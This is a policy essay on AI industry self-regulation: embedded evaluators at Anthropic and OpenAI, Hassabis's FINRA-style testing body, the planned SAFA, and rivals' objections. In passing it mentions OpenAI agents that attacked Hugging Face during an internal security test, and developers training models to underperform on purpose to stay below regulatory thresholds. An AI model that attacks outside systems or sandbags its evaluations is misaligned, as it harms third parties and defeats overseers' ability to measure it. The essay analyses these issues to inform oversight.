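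Membership tiers matter less if the board only pays for events and staff and leaves technical decisions to contributors. They would matter a great deal if the board set the capability threshold at which safety rules apply. Even without tiers, a company that can send ten engineers to every meeting has an advantage over a charity whose one expert covers several committees. In the worst case, the company can fill a meeting with its own staff before a vote.

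The Model Context Protocol also weakens the claim that outsiders reject standards written by one firm. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, months before Anthropic handed it to the foundation. But the protocol made their products more useful, whereas a safety standard may delay them. Rivals are likely to care more about who wrote a standard when following it costs them money.

### What makes consultation effective

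If the members keep the votes, outsiders depend on the procedure by which the members hear them. Four features seem especially important.

- Outsiders see drafts early, while the members can still change the main choices. Someone who sees a capability threshold a week before the launch can correct its wording but probably not its level.
- The members have a duty to answer. American regulators, for example, must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they do not. A private body has no such court behind it, but it could still publish its reasons for rejecting each main objection.
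- Outsiders have access to evidence. A critic who has not seen the test results can only say that a standard looks too weak, and the members can reply that the confidential data prove otherwise.
- Outsiders have a right to publish dissent. Without it, the members can list everyone they consulted and leave readers to assume that those people agreed.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a useful test because rival companies founded it and later added outsiders. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set it up in 2017. Its members share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that when one company finds a video, the others can recognise copies. After a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the founders turned GIFCT into an independent non-profit with a board of company representatives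 and an Independent Advisory Committee of members from governments, universities and civil society.

GIFCT does fairly well on early involvement. In 2021 it commissioned outside experts to propose ways to widen the database, and then added categories such as attackers' manifestos. It also published a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR. It does less well on the duty to answer, because the committee only advises and the companies' board decides.

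GIFCT is weakest on access to evidence. It publishes figures about its database, but independent researchers can't freely inspect the material behind the hashes, so they can't tell how often the companies have flagged news footage or evidence of war crimes by mistake. A coalition of human rights groups publicly criticised GIFCT in July 2020, partly because governments would sit on a committee described as independent. The groups were free to do so because they were outside GIFCT. The advisory committee gave GIFCT more advice, but it left the public with little means of checking what the companies flag.

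### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who get much closer to the evidence but are not members. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Altman also promised "employee-like access".

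More than 100 people soon signed a letter on what this should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. It also says an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines.

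Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, meets this condition poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has a commercial reason not to upset Anthropic.

The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' sources, quoted by The Indian Express, said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, partly because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

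On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Anthropic offers evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

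OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults, so its work looks more like consulting than inspection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give enough detail to compare those two organisations' terms with METR's at Anthropic.

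| Evaluator and host | What it can see | What limits its reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, training records and employees | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs its confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
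| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

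Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is more sympathetic. It welcomes the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms seem to support that conclusion. The programme still improves on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable.

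Access also depends on employees who are willing to speak. In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who hear about the dismissals may become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

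An earlier METR project shows the value and limits of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The public could hardly have learned this any other way. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the assessment harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

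His reason is serious, since helping rivals accelerate would increase the danger that METR was studying. However, the more a company redacts, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's word, and the more the evaluator's independence matters. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that independence, arguing that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the companies. The head of one, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

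Such ties suggest that evaluators and companies may overlook the same things. They don't show that any finding is wrong, and few people learn how frontier models work without having been close to a frontier developer. Evaluators also have no mandate from the wider public. A team that studies whether models deceive their developers can't represent a trade union or a small firm that will have to comply with the resulting standard.

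Judged as consultation, the programmes do best on evidence, particularly at Anthropic, and fairly well on dissent, because evaluators can say publicly when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Some evaluators also see models before release. However, the published terms do not include a general duty for the company to respond to evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

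### Slow, vague and without influence

An open body can move quickly. MLCommons announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023 and released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, which covers twelve categories of hazard, in December 2024. The FMF's information-sharing agreement took longer, at twenty months. PAI, another open body, was slower still and took more than two years to engage with specific policy questions. The MLCommons group had a definite product to finish, and engineers could try out each version. It also kept the official test questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, which shows that an open body can keep some things confidential.

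Nobody should hold a public consultation during an emergency, such as when attackers could be exploiting a newly discovered flaw. But outsiders can help write the rules beforehand, including who must be told about a flaw and how soon, without learning the details of any particular flaw. Once the danger has passed, they can also review the decisions made.

Vagueness comes largely from requiring consensus. If a hundred organisations must all approve a text, it will contain only what the most reluctant member can accept. A body could instead decide by majority and publish the minority's objections, as judges do. The text would be clearer, though a company that disliked it could cite the dissent as a reason to ignore it.

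The most serious worry is about legitimacy. A company gets credit as soon as it announces that it will consult respected outsiders, before those outsiders know whether anyone will listen to them. In July 2020, Accountable Tech (2020) and other advocacy groups made this argument to five members of Facebook's Oversight Board, created to review the company's content decisions, and urged them to demand real authority for the Board or publicly step down.

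Resigning is a weak threat, because an outsider can do it only once and the company may find a more agreeable replacement. Outsiders have more bargaining power before they join, while the company still wants to use their names. They could then insist on a written commitment that the company will answer them, and on the right to disclose publicly what it refused them. Transluce has secured part of this at OpenAI, where it will report publicly what access it requested and whether the company granted it.

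## The case for a self-regulator that every covered developer must join

A careless developer can refuse to join a closed body or ignore an open one's recommendations. Some people therefore want a law that places every developer above a certain threshold under one regulator that the industry would fund and help run. American brokers have long worked under such a regulator, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which became the usual model for AI proposals in 2026.

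### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026, while he was the company's chief executive. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, with FINRA as his example. Its main job would be to test models. It would write the procedures and, where national security is at stake, work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on the testing. The tests would measure a model's abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Developers would help design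 the first tests. Later the body would write its own and, like MLCommons, keep the questions secret. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the procedure had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the US market. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but he doesn't say who would decide when to impose it. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He mentions this only briefly and doesn't explain how the body would deal with a developer that refused.

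Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries high enough to attract good researchers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not say how many seats the leading developers would have or whether anyone would represent consumers or workers.

The body would cover, as a "Frontier Lab", any organisation whose model scores above a benchmark threshold, whatever its country and whether or not it publishes the model's parameters. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Competitors would not vote on whether to admit a newcomer, which answers the complaint that the members of a closed body judge their own successors. But the essay leaves open whether a Frontier Lab would get a vote in the body. It describes a duty to submit models for testing,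 which a developer could have without being a member in any useful sense.

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials, and he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded warmly. Nadella's support means more than Dorsey's or Levie's, because Block and Box don't build frontier models and would not have to submit any.

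Amodei wanted a stricter regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, and says that from its first day it would have the power to block a model's release. Hassabis's industry-funded body has two practical advantages. It can pay salaries that a government agency cannot, and it can start work before Congress passes a law. But until there is a law, the developers that most need testing can decline it.

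### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises this work.

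Brokers must belong to FINRA because Congress requires it, but membership in its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was originally voluntary. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members, and the NASD registered the following year. Members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. From the 1960s the SEC directly regulated the firms that stayed out. Since 1983, Congress has required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA took over in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

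The law limits FINRA's choice of members as well as brokers' choice about whether to join. FINRA must admit any registered broker that meets its published standards and has no disqualifying record, and a firm it rejects can appeal to the SEC. FINRA's rules may not restrict competition more than the purposes of the securities laws require. Applicants to the FMF have no such protections.

On FINRA's board, public governors must outnumber industry governors, and a public governor may not have a significant business relationship with a broker. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, so the large firms can't fill all the elected seats even though they employ far more brokers.

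A new FINRA rule usually needs the SEC's approval. After FINRA's board approves the rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the deadline, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, which can last until 240 days after publication. Some minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

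This timetable would be awkward for AI, because tests on Hassabis's quarterly schedule would change at least twice in 240 days. A supervising agency could avoid this problem by approving the rules on coverage, penalties and appeals in advance and letting the body replace individual tests on its own. The agency would still need people who could tell whether a new test was easier than the old one.

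Discipline begins with an investigation, in which FINRA can demand documents and testimony. If the firm doesn't settle, the case goes to a panel, normally a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with more non-industry than industry members, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

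Impartial industry panellists would be hard to find in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually find two people who don't compete directly with the accused. With six covered developers, anyone currently employed by another member would work for a rival. An AI body would probably have to use retired staff, academics or professional judges, and would lose some of the up-to-date knowledge that is supposed to make self-regulation better than government regulation.

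The brokerage Alpine Securities has challenged the constitutionality of the whole system. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of disobeying part of the order and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing among other things that Congress cannot hand such power to a private organisation. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine was likely to win on its narrow argument that FINRA could not use the fast procedure to expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the hearing go ahead and did not settle the broader constitutional questions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

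The ruling was preliminary, but it matters for an AI regulator with compulsory membership. Unlike expulsion from a voluntary club, expulsion from FINRA shuts a firm out of most of its business. A private body that could keep a model off the whole US market would have similar power, and the court's reasoning suggests that a government agency should be able to review such a decision before it takes effect. That review would delay action against a model that seemed dangerous. Congress could avoid the delay by leaving emergency bans to the agency and giving the private body only the ordinary tests.

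Compulsory membership also does little about conduct that the rules don't cover. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA while he was running one of the largest frauds in history. He ran it through an advisory business, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction, although a committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had seen facts they should have pursued. Hassabis's proposal has a similar gap, because its review comes shortly before release. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test inside the company. To prevent this, a regulator would have to oversee training and internal use, which is closer to what Amodei's embedded evaluators do.

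### Coverage and seats

With a voluntary body, people argue about which firms to admit, and members of a closed one may want to keep a rival out so that it doesn't receive their warnings. Once a law makes participation compulsory, people argue about the threshold for coverage instead, and developers may want a rival included so that it has to carry the same burdens. A 30-day review, for instance, would hurt a start-up with only one product far more than it would hurt Google.

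The threshold for coverage can be fixed or can move with the leaders. Suppose the best model scores 80 on some index of capability, a follower's model scores 65, and both improve by 15 points a year. If the threshold is fixed at 75, the body will cover the follower in eight months. If the body covers only models within 10 points of the best, it will never cover the follower, even though in a year the follower will have a model as capable as the one that worries people today. But a fixed threshold has the opposite fault of eventually covering developers far behind the leaders. A university whose model scores 30 and improves at the same rate will cross it in three years, when the best model will score 125.

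Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI capabilities, which is compatible with either a moving or a fixed threshold. A moving threshold is suited to finding new dangers, because those are likely to appear first in the best models. A fixed threshold makes more sense for controlling a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, since a model does not become less dangerous when somebody else builds a better one. A body could reasonably use both, with full tests for the leading developers and a shorter list for everyone above the fixed threshold.

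A benchmark threshold also gives developers that want to avoid regulation a reason to score just below it, and they could train their models to do badly on the relevant questions. Hassabis's secret tests would stop developers from inflating their scores, but secrecy is less of an obstacle to lowering them, because a model only has to recognise the subject and get enough answers wrong. The body would need to test models itself, with enough access to detect deliberate underperformance.

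Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Accountants can check these figures, and a company knows well in advance whether it will exceed them. But a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would be exempt even if it built the best model in the world. Hassabis's rule would cover that start-up and exempt a rich company with a mediocre model.

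The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress also has no self-regulator. Baker Botts describes it as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A developer could therefore release a model unless the government won in court, whereas in the final stage of Hassabis's plan it could not release a model until the model had passed.

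Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for a government regulator, with obligations for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate there. It has not yet said where the threshold will be (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Coverage can therefore be compulsory without self-regulation. The case for a self-regulator has to be that the industry would do the work better than officials could, or would agree to it sooner.

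Critics doubt that developers should write the rules at all. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that rule-makers need developers' expertise but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. It calls for standards that are mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government. FINRA meets some of this demand, because the SEC can reject its rules. But the self-regulator usually writes the first draft, and a government agency with fewer experts may struggle to see what the draft left out.

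Board seats matter for the same reason. If six covered developers each had a seat and public members held the other seven, the public members would have a majority, but the developers could win a vote by persuading just one of them. In FINRA, small and large brokers often want different things, which makes it harder for the industry side to act together. Six developers near the frontier would have more in common, including an interest in keeping a seventh from catching up. A larger public majority would help, as would having someone other than the existing board choose the public members. FINRA's model is weak on this last point because its board appoints its public governors.

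### SAFA, a self-regulator without a law

For a time the US government seemed likely to adopt a version of the FINRA model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on it, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. 李 reports that the White House then drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled amid opposition from rival companies.

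Press accounts of the draft give few other details, so it is unclear which agency would have supervised the regulator or who would have sat on its board. The order probably could not have made membership compulsory, as it is for FINRA, because a president can direct federal agencies but generally needs a statute to make private companies join an organisation. The president could have told agencies to buy AI only from members, which would have put pressure on most large American developers but very little on those that don't sell to the government.

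According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is their attempt to do so. Nearly everything known about its design comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information. OpenAI confirmed only that the companies were working on a standards body.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. This may be especially useful, because a promise to test a model "adequately" means little until somebody says which tests count.

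The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already runs some, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up with more complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that people in the industry question its technical expertise. Some in the working group wanted to add tests on top of CAISI's. If CAISI is short of staff and money, the industry has a good reason to pay for more testing, but there is also reason to doubt that CAISI could supervise SAFA as the SEC supervises FINRA.

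The people being considered to lead SAFA come from both political parties and include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 cautions that the companies had not formally contacted everyone on the list and that some may no longer be candidates.

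The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes might be advising the organisation that certifies METR. Christiano's board seat would probably stop him from counting as a public member under a rule like FINRA's. The conflicts may be manageable, since that rule applies to governors rather than advisers, but SAFA would need to explain how it would manage them.

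SAFA's membership rules were also unsettled in September. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first assessments. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and give open-weight developers little say in the standards. In his essay, Hassabis proposed a place on the board for representatives of open-weight developers. None of the reports mentions a similar promise for SAFA.

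The comparison with FINRA is weak at several points.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take part | Nearly every broker that serves the public must join | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling in the US | None reported |
| Supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | No government oversight |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent experts and open-source representatives; proportions not stated | Not settled |
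| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then a federal court | Not described | None reported |

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based their plan on FINRA but had first wanted federal oversight. Without that oversight, SAFA would resemble FINRA in its tasks and funding but lack most of what makes FINRA effective. If it decided that one of Meta's models had crossed the threshold, Meta could ignore the decision. The lack of a statute also leaves the founders more exposed to competition law than FINRA's members are.

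FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, also began with voluntary membership, but it had a statute and a supervising agency from the start, and its members could make it expensive for a broker to stay out. SAFA would need other sources of pressure, such as large customers or insurers that might insist on a SAFA-certified audit. The White House Accord could also help. Its signatories, which include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, promised to use independent auditors or evaluators, but the text does not identify them or specify in detail what they must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. If those companies chose SAFA-certified auditors, they would be held to SAFA's standards without joining. But they could choose other auditors, and the Accord has no penalty for choosing lenient ones.

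Private standards might still prepare the way for a law. SAFA could find out which tests work and train auditors, and Congress could later adopt the parts that proved useful. But legislators might treat SAFA's existence as a reason to wait. According to 李, someone who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. At least one of SAFA's planners has continued to ask for legislation. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that on 30 November Amodei called for government-approved testing and outside audits that could block unsafe systems.

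As of early December 2026, SAFA is best described as a plan. One news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in early October. But in the last week of September its organisers were reportedly still discussing who would run it and whether it would test models, and they hoped to launch around the end of the year. They could have moved faster than expected, but a launch would normally come with an announcement from the companies, a named chief executive or a founding document, and the claim deserves little weight without one of these.

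## The case against a joint body, made by rivals outside the leading group

Three of the people who reportedly stopped Washington from creating a FINRA for AI run companies outside the group that is planning SAFA. They are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI business is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Reporters reconstructed their objections to the regulator from unnamed sources. Combined with Zuckerberg's and Huang's public statements, those objections make a fairly strong case against a joint body. The case is that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google designed one, they would write rules that suit them and make their lead permanent, and that the rules would be unnecessary because every developer already has good reason to build safe products.

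### How a rule can protect the firms that wrote it

A company that helps to write a safety standard will tend to write its own practices into it. Suppose the standard requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from all its users. This is easy for a company that runs its best models on computers it controls. A developer of open-weight models can't comply, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, and it can run on a personal computer, according to Fortune (2026). The companies that wrote such a rule could sincerely believe in it and still put a competitor out of part of its business.

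Even a rule that every developer can follow may burden rivals more than the firms that wrote it. If each covered developer had to pay for a $20 million audit every year, the audit would take 0.03% of revenue at a firm with $65 billion and 20% at one with $100 million. The large firm might welcome the audit even if it did nothing for safety, since the cost is trivial and could keep a future competitor out of the market.

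But this depends on how the rule sets the cost. The table compares four versions, with invented figures for the exemption and the cheaper audit.

| Version of the rule | Firm with $65 billion in revenue | Firm with $100 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The same audit for both | $20 million (0.03%) | $20 million (20%) |
| No audit below $500 million in revenue | $20 million (0.03%) | Nothing |
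| A cheaper audit for a less capable model | $20 million (0.03%) | $1 million (1%) |
| Two full audits, paid for by a levy on revenue | $39.9 million (0.06%) | $61,000 (0.06%) |

The exemption protects the small firm but leaves its model unexamined, however dangerous it is. Scaling the audit to capability avoids that mistake, but a small firm with an excellent model would be back to paying 20%. The levy seems best, because it can fund audits according to each firm's revenue and still make them more thorough for more capable models. It would also make the large firm pay for most of its competitor's audit, so the three leading developers might not propose it.

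The cost of an audit explains why a start-up might object, but hardly why Meta or Nvidia would. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Meta took in $60.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so a $20 million audit would be as trivial for Meta as for the leaders. In July, Axios found that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted rules only for a small class of frontier models. Such rules would spare most start-ups but might well cover Meta and SpaceXAI.

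These larger rivals have reason to fear the founders' control over the rules. The body might set its threshold just low enough to cover them, or its founders might learn about their unreleased models through the testing. Critics have similar worries about FINRA. In its article on Hassabis's proposal, Fortune noted that self-regulators can at least appear to have conflicts of interest, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA's conduct.

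Zuckerberg makes a broader argument about power in Meta's essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He concludes that society is safest when many people and companies have powerful AI and can check one another. He would also like several frontier developers to train their models towards different values.

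For a joint body, this argument concerns safety as well as fairness. If three companies choose the tests that everyone must pass, every developer may overlook the same faults. However, developers could still run their own additional tests. The lawyer example is also an easy case for this argument, because a court hears both sides before it decides, whereas someone can release a virus before anyone has a chance to respond. Zuckerberg accepts that there are few precedents for judging biological risks, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples start to emerge.

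### Whether each firm can set its own pace

On 12 September, Amodei called on developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development, and Zuckerberg responded three days later in a post on X. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as safe training allows and can do so on its own, NDTV Profit reports. He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company whose system causes harm may have to pay for it. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) also reports his main example, that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait.

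Zuckerberg wants more independent evaluators, from a wider range of organisations. His August essay says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release against them. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers to help it repair weaknesses in critical systems. A company can do all of this without an agreement with its competitors.

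Huang went further at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said the industry could have both speed and safety, and added, "We don't need new laws — we don't need new regulations". Speed and safety can go together, because better tools may help a company find faults sooner, and customers will pay for an agent they can trust with their bank account.

The Muse delay suggests that a company may slow down without a pact. But the public has only Meta's word for the reason, and even if safety was a reason, the model may also have been unfinished in other ways. The delay was also a single decision by a company that was not in the lead.

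Zuckerberg's own essay gives reasons to doubt that such restraint will last. He writes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", which is why a company might skip two months of testing. He also describes a dilemma about recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can work on improving themselves, any developer that doesn't give them substantial computing power for it will fall behind. He argues that Meta and others should devote enough to remain competitive and use most of their computing power to serve people. But how much is enough depends on how much rivals devote, so each company could keep increasing its share because the others do. A coordination body is supposed to solve this collective action problem.

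The argument from customers also leaves out harms that customers don't mind. Zuckerberg wants alignment to mean that an agent shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. A user might be happy with an agent that broke into someone else's computer to finish a job. Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it in July, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a different product.

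Liability helps here because outsiders can sue. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on prevention.

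Liability is also slow. TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* reports that in August Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The prospect of being sued did not prevent the dispute, and the settlement came long after children began using the products.

These gaps justify rules for third-party harm, but they don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should write them. Someone who distrusts the three companies could consistently ask for a government regulator instead. Huang opposes all new laws, which rules out that option too, and his opposition is the hardest part of the case to defend.

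### How the plan for a regulator stalled

Technology executives had reportedly helped stop an earlier order. On 21 May, Trump dropped an order he had been about to sign, which would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* sets out the competing accounts. Politico reported that David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, phoned him that morning to object. The Washington Post reported calls from Musk and Zuckerberg as well. Musk called this false and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also blames all three men, citing unnamed sources, and adds that OpenAI supported the order. Trump later signed a slimmer version.

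In mid-August, officials described the FINRA plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian report on Politico's coverage. Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone in the week of 17 August, and Trump apparently placed the call.

Politico's two anonymous sources differ about what Zuckerberg wanted. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, a senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person briefed on the call said he did not ask Trump to change course, but urged him to appoint people who shared Trump's preference for light regulation. Both accounts could be true, since Zuckerberg may have opposed the plan but asked only for sympathetic appointees. The News International's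 *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) presents the second account as fact and credits Business Insider. This is probably not independent confirmation, because Business Insider's story seems to rely on the same two people. Meta declined to comment.

On his podcast on 21 August, Sacks instead proposed a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. He compared the FINRA plan to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval. Sacks said Musk supported his idea. Musk did not respond to reporters' questions about this, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* observes that industry would have run either body, so officials were arguing about how much self-regulation to have.

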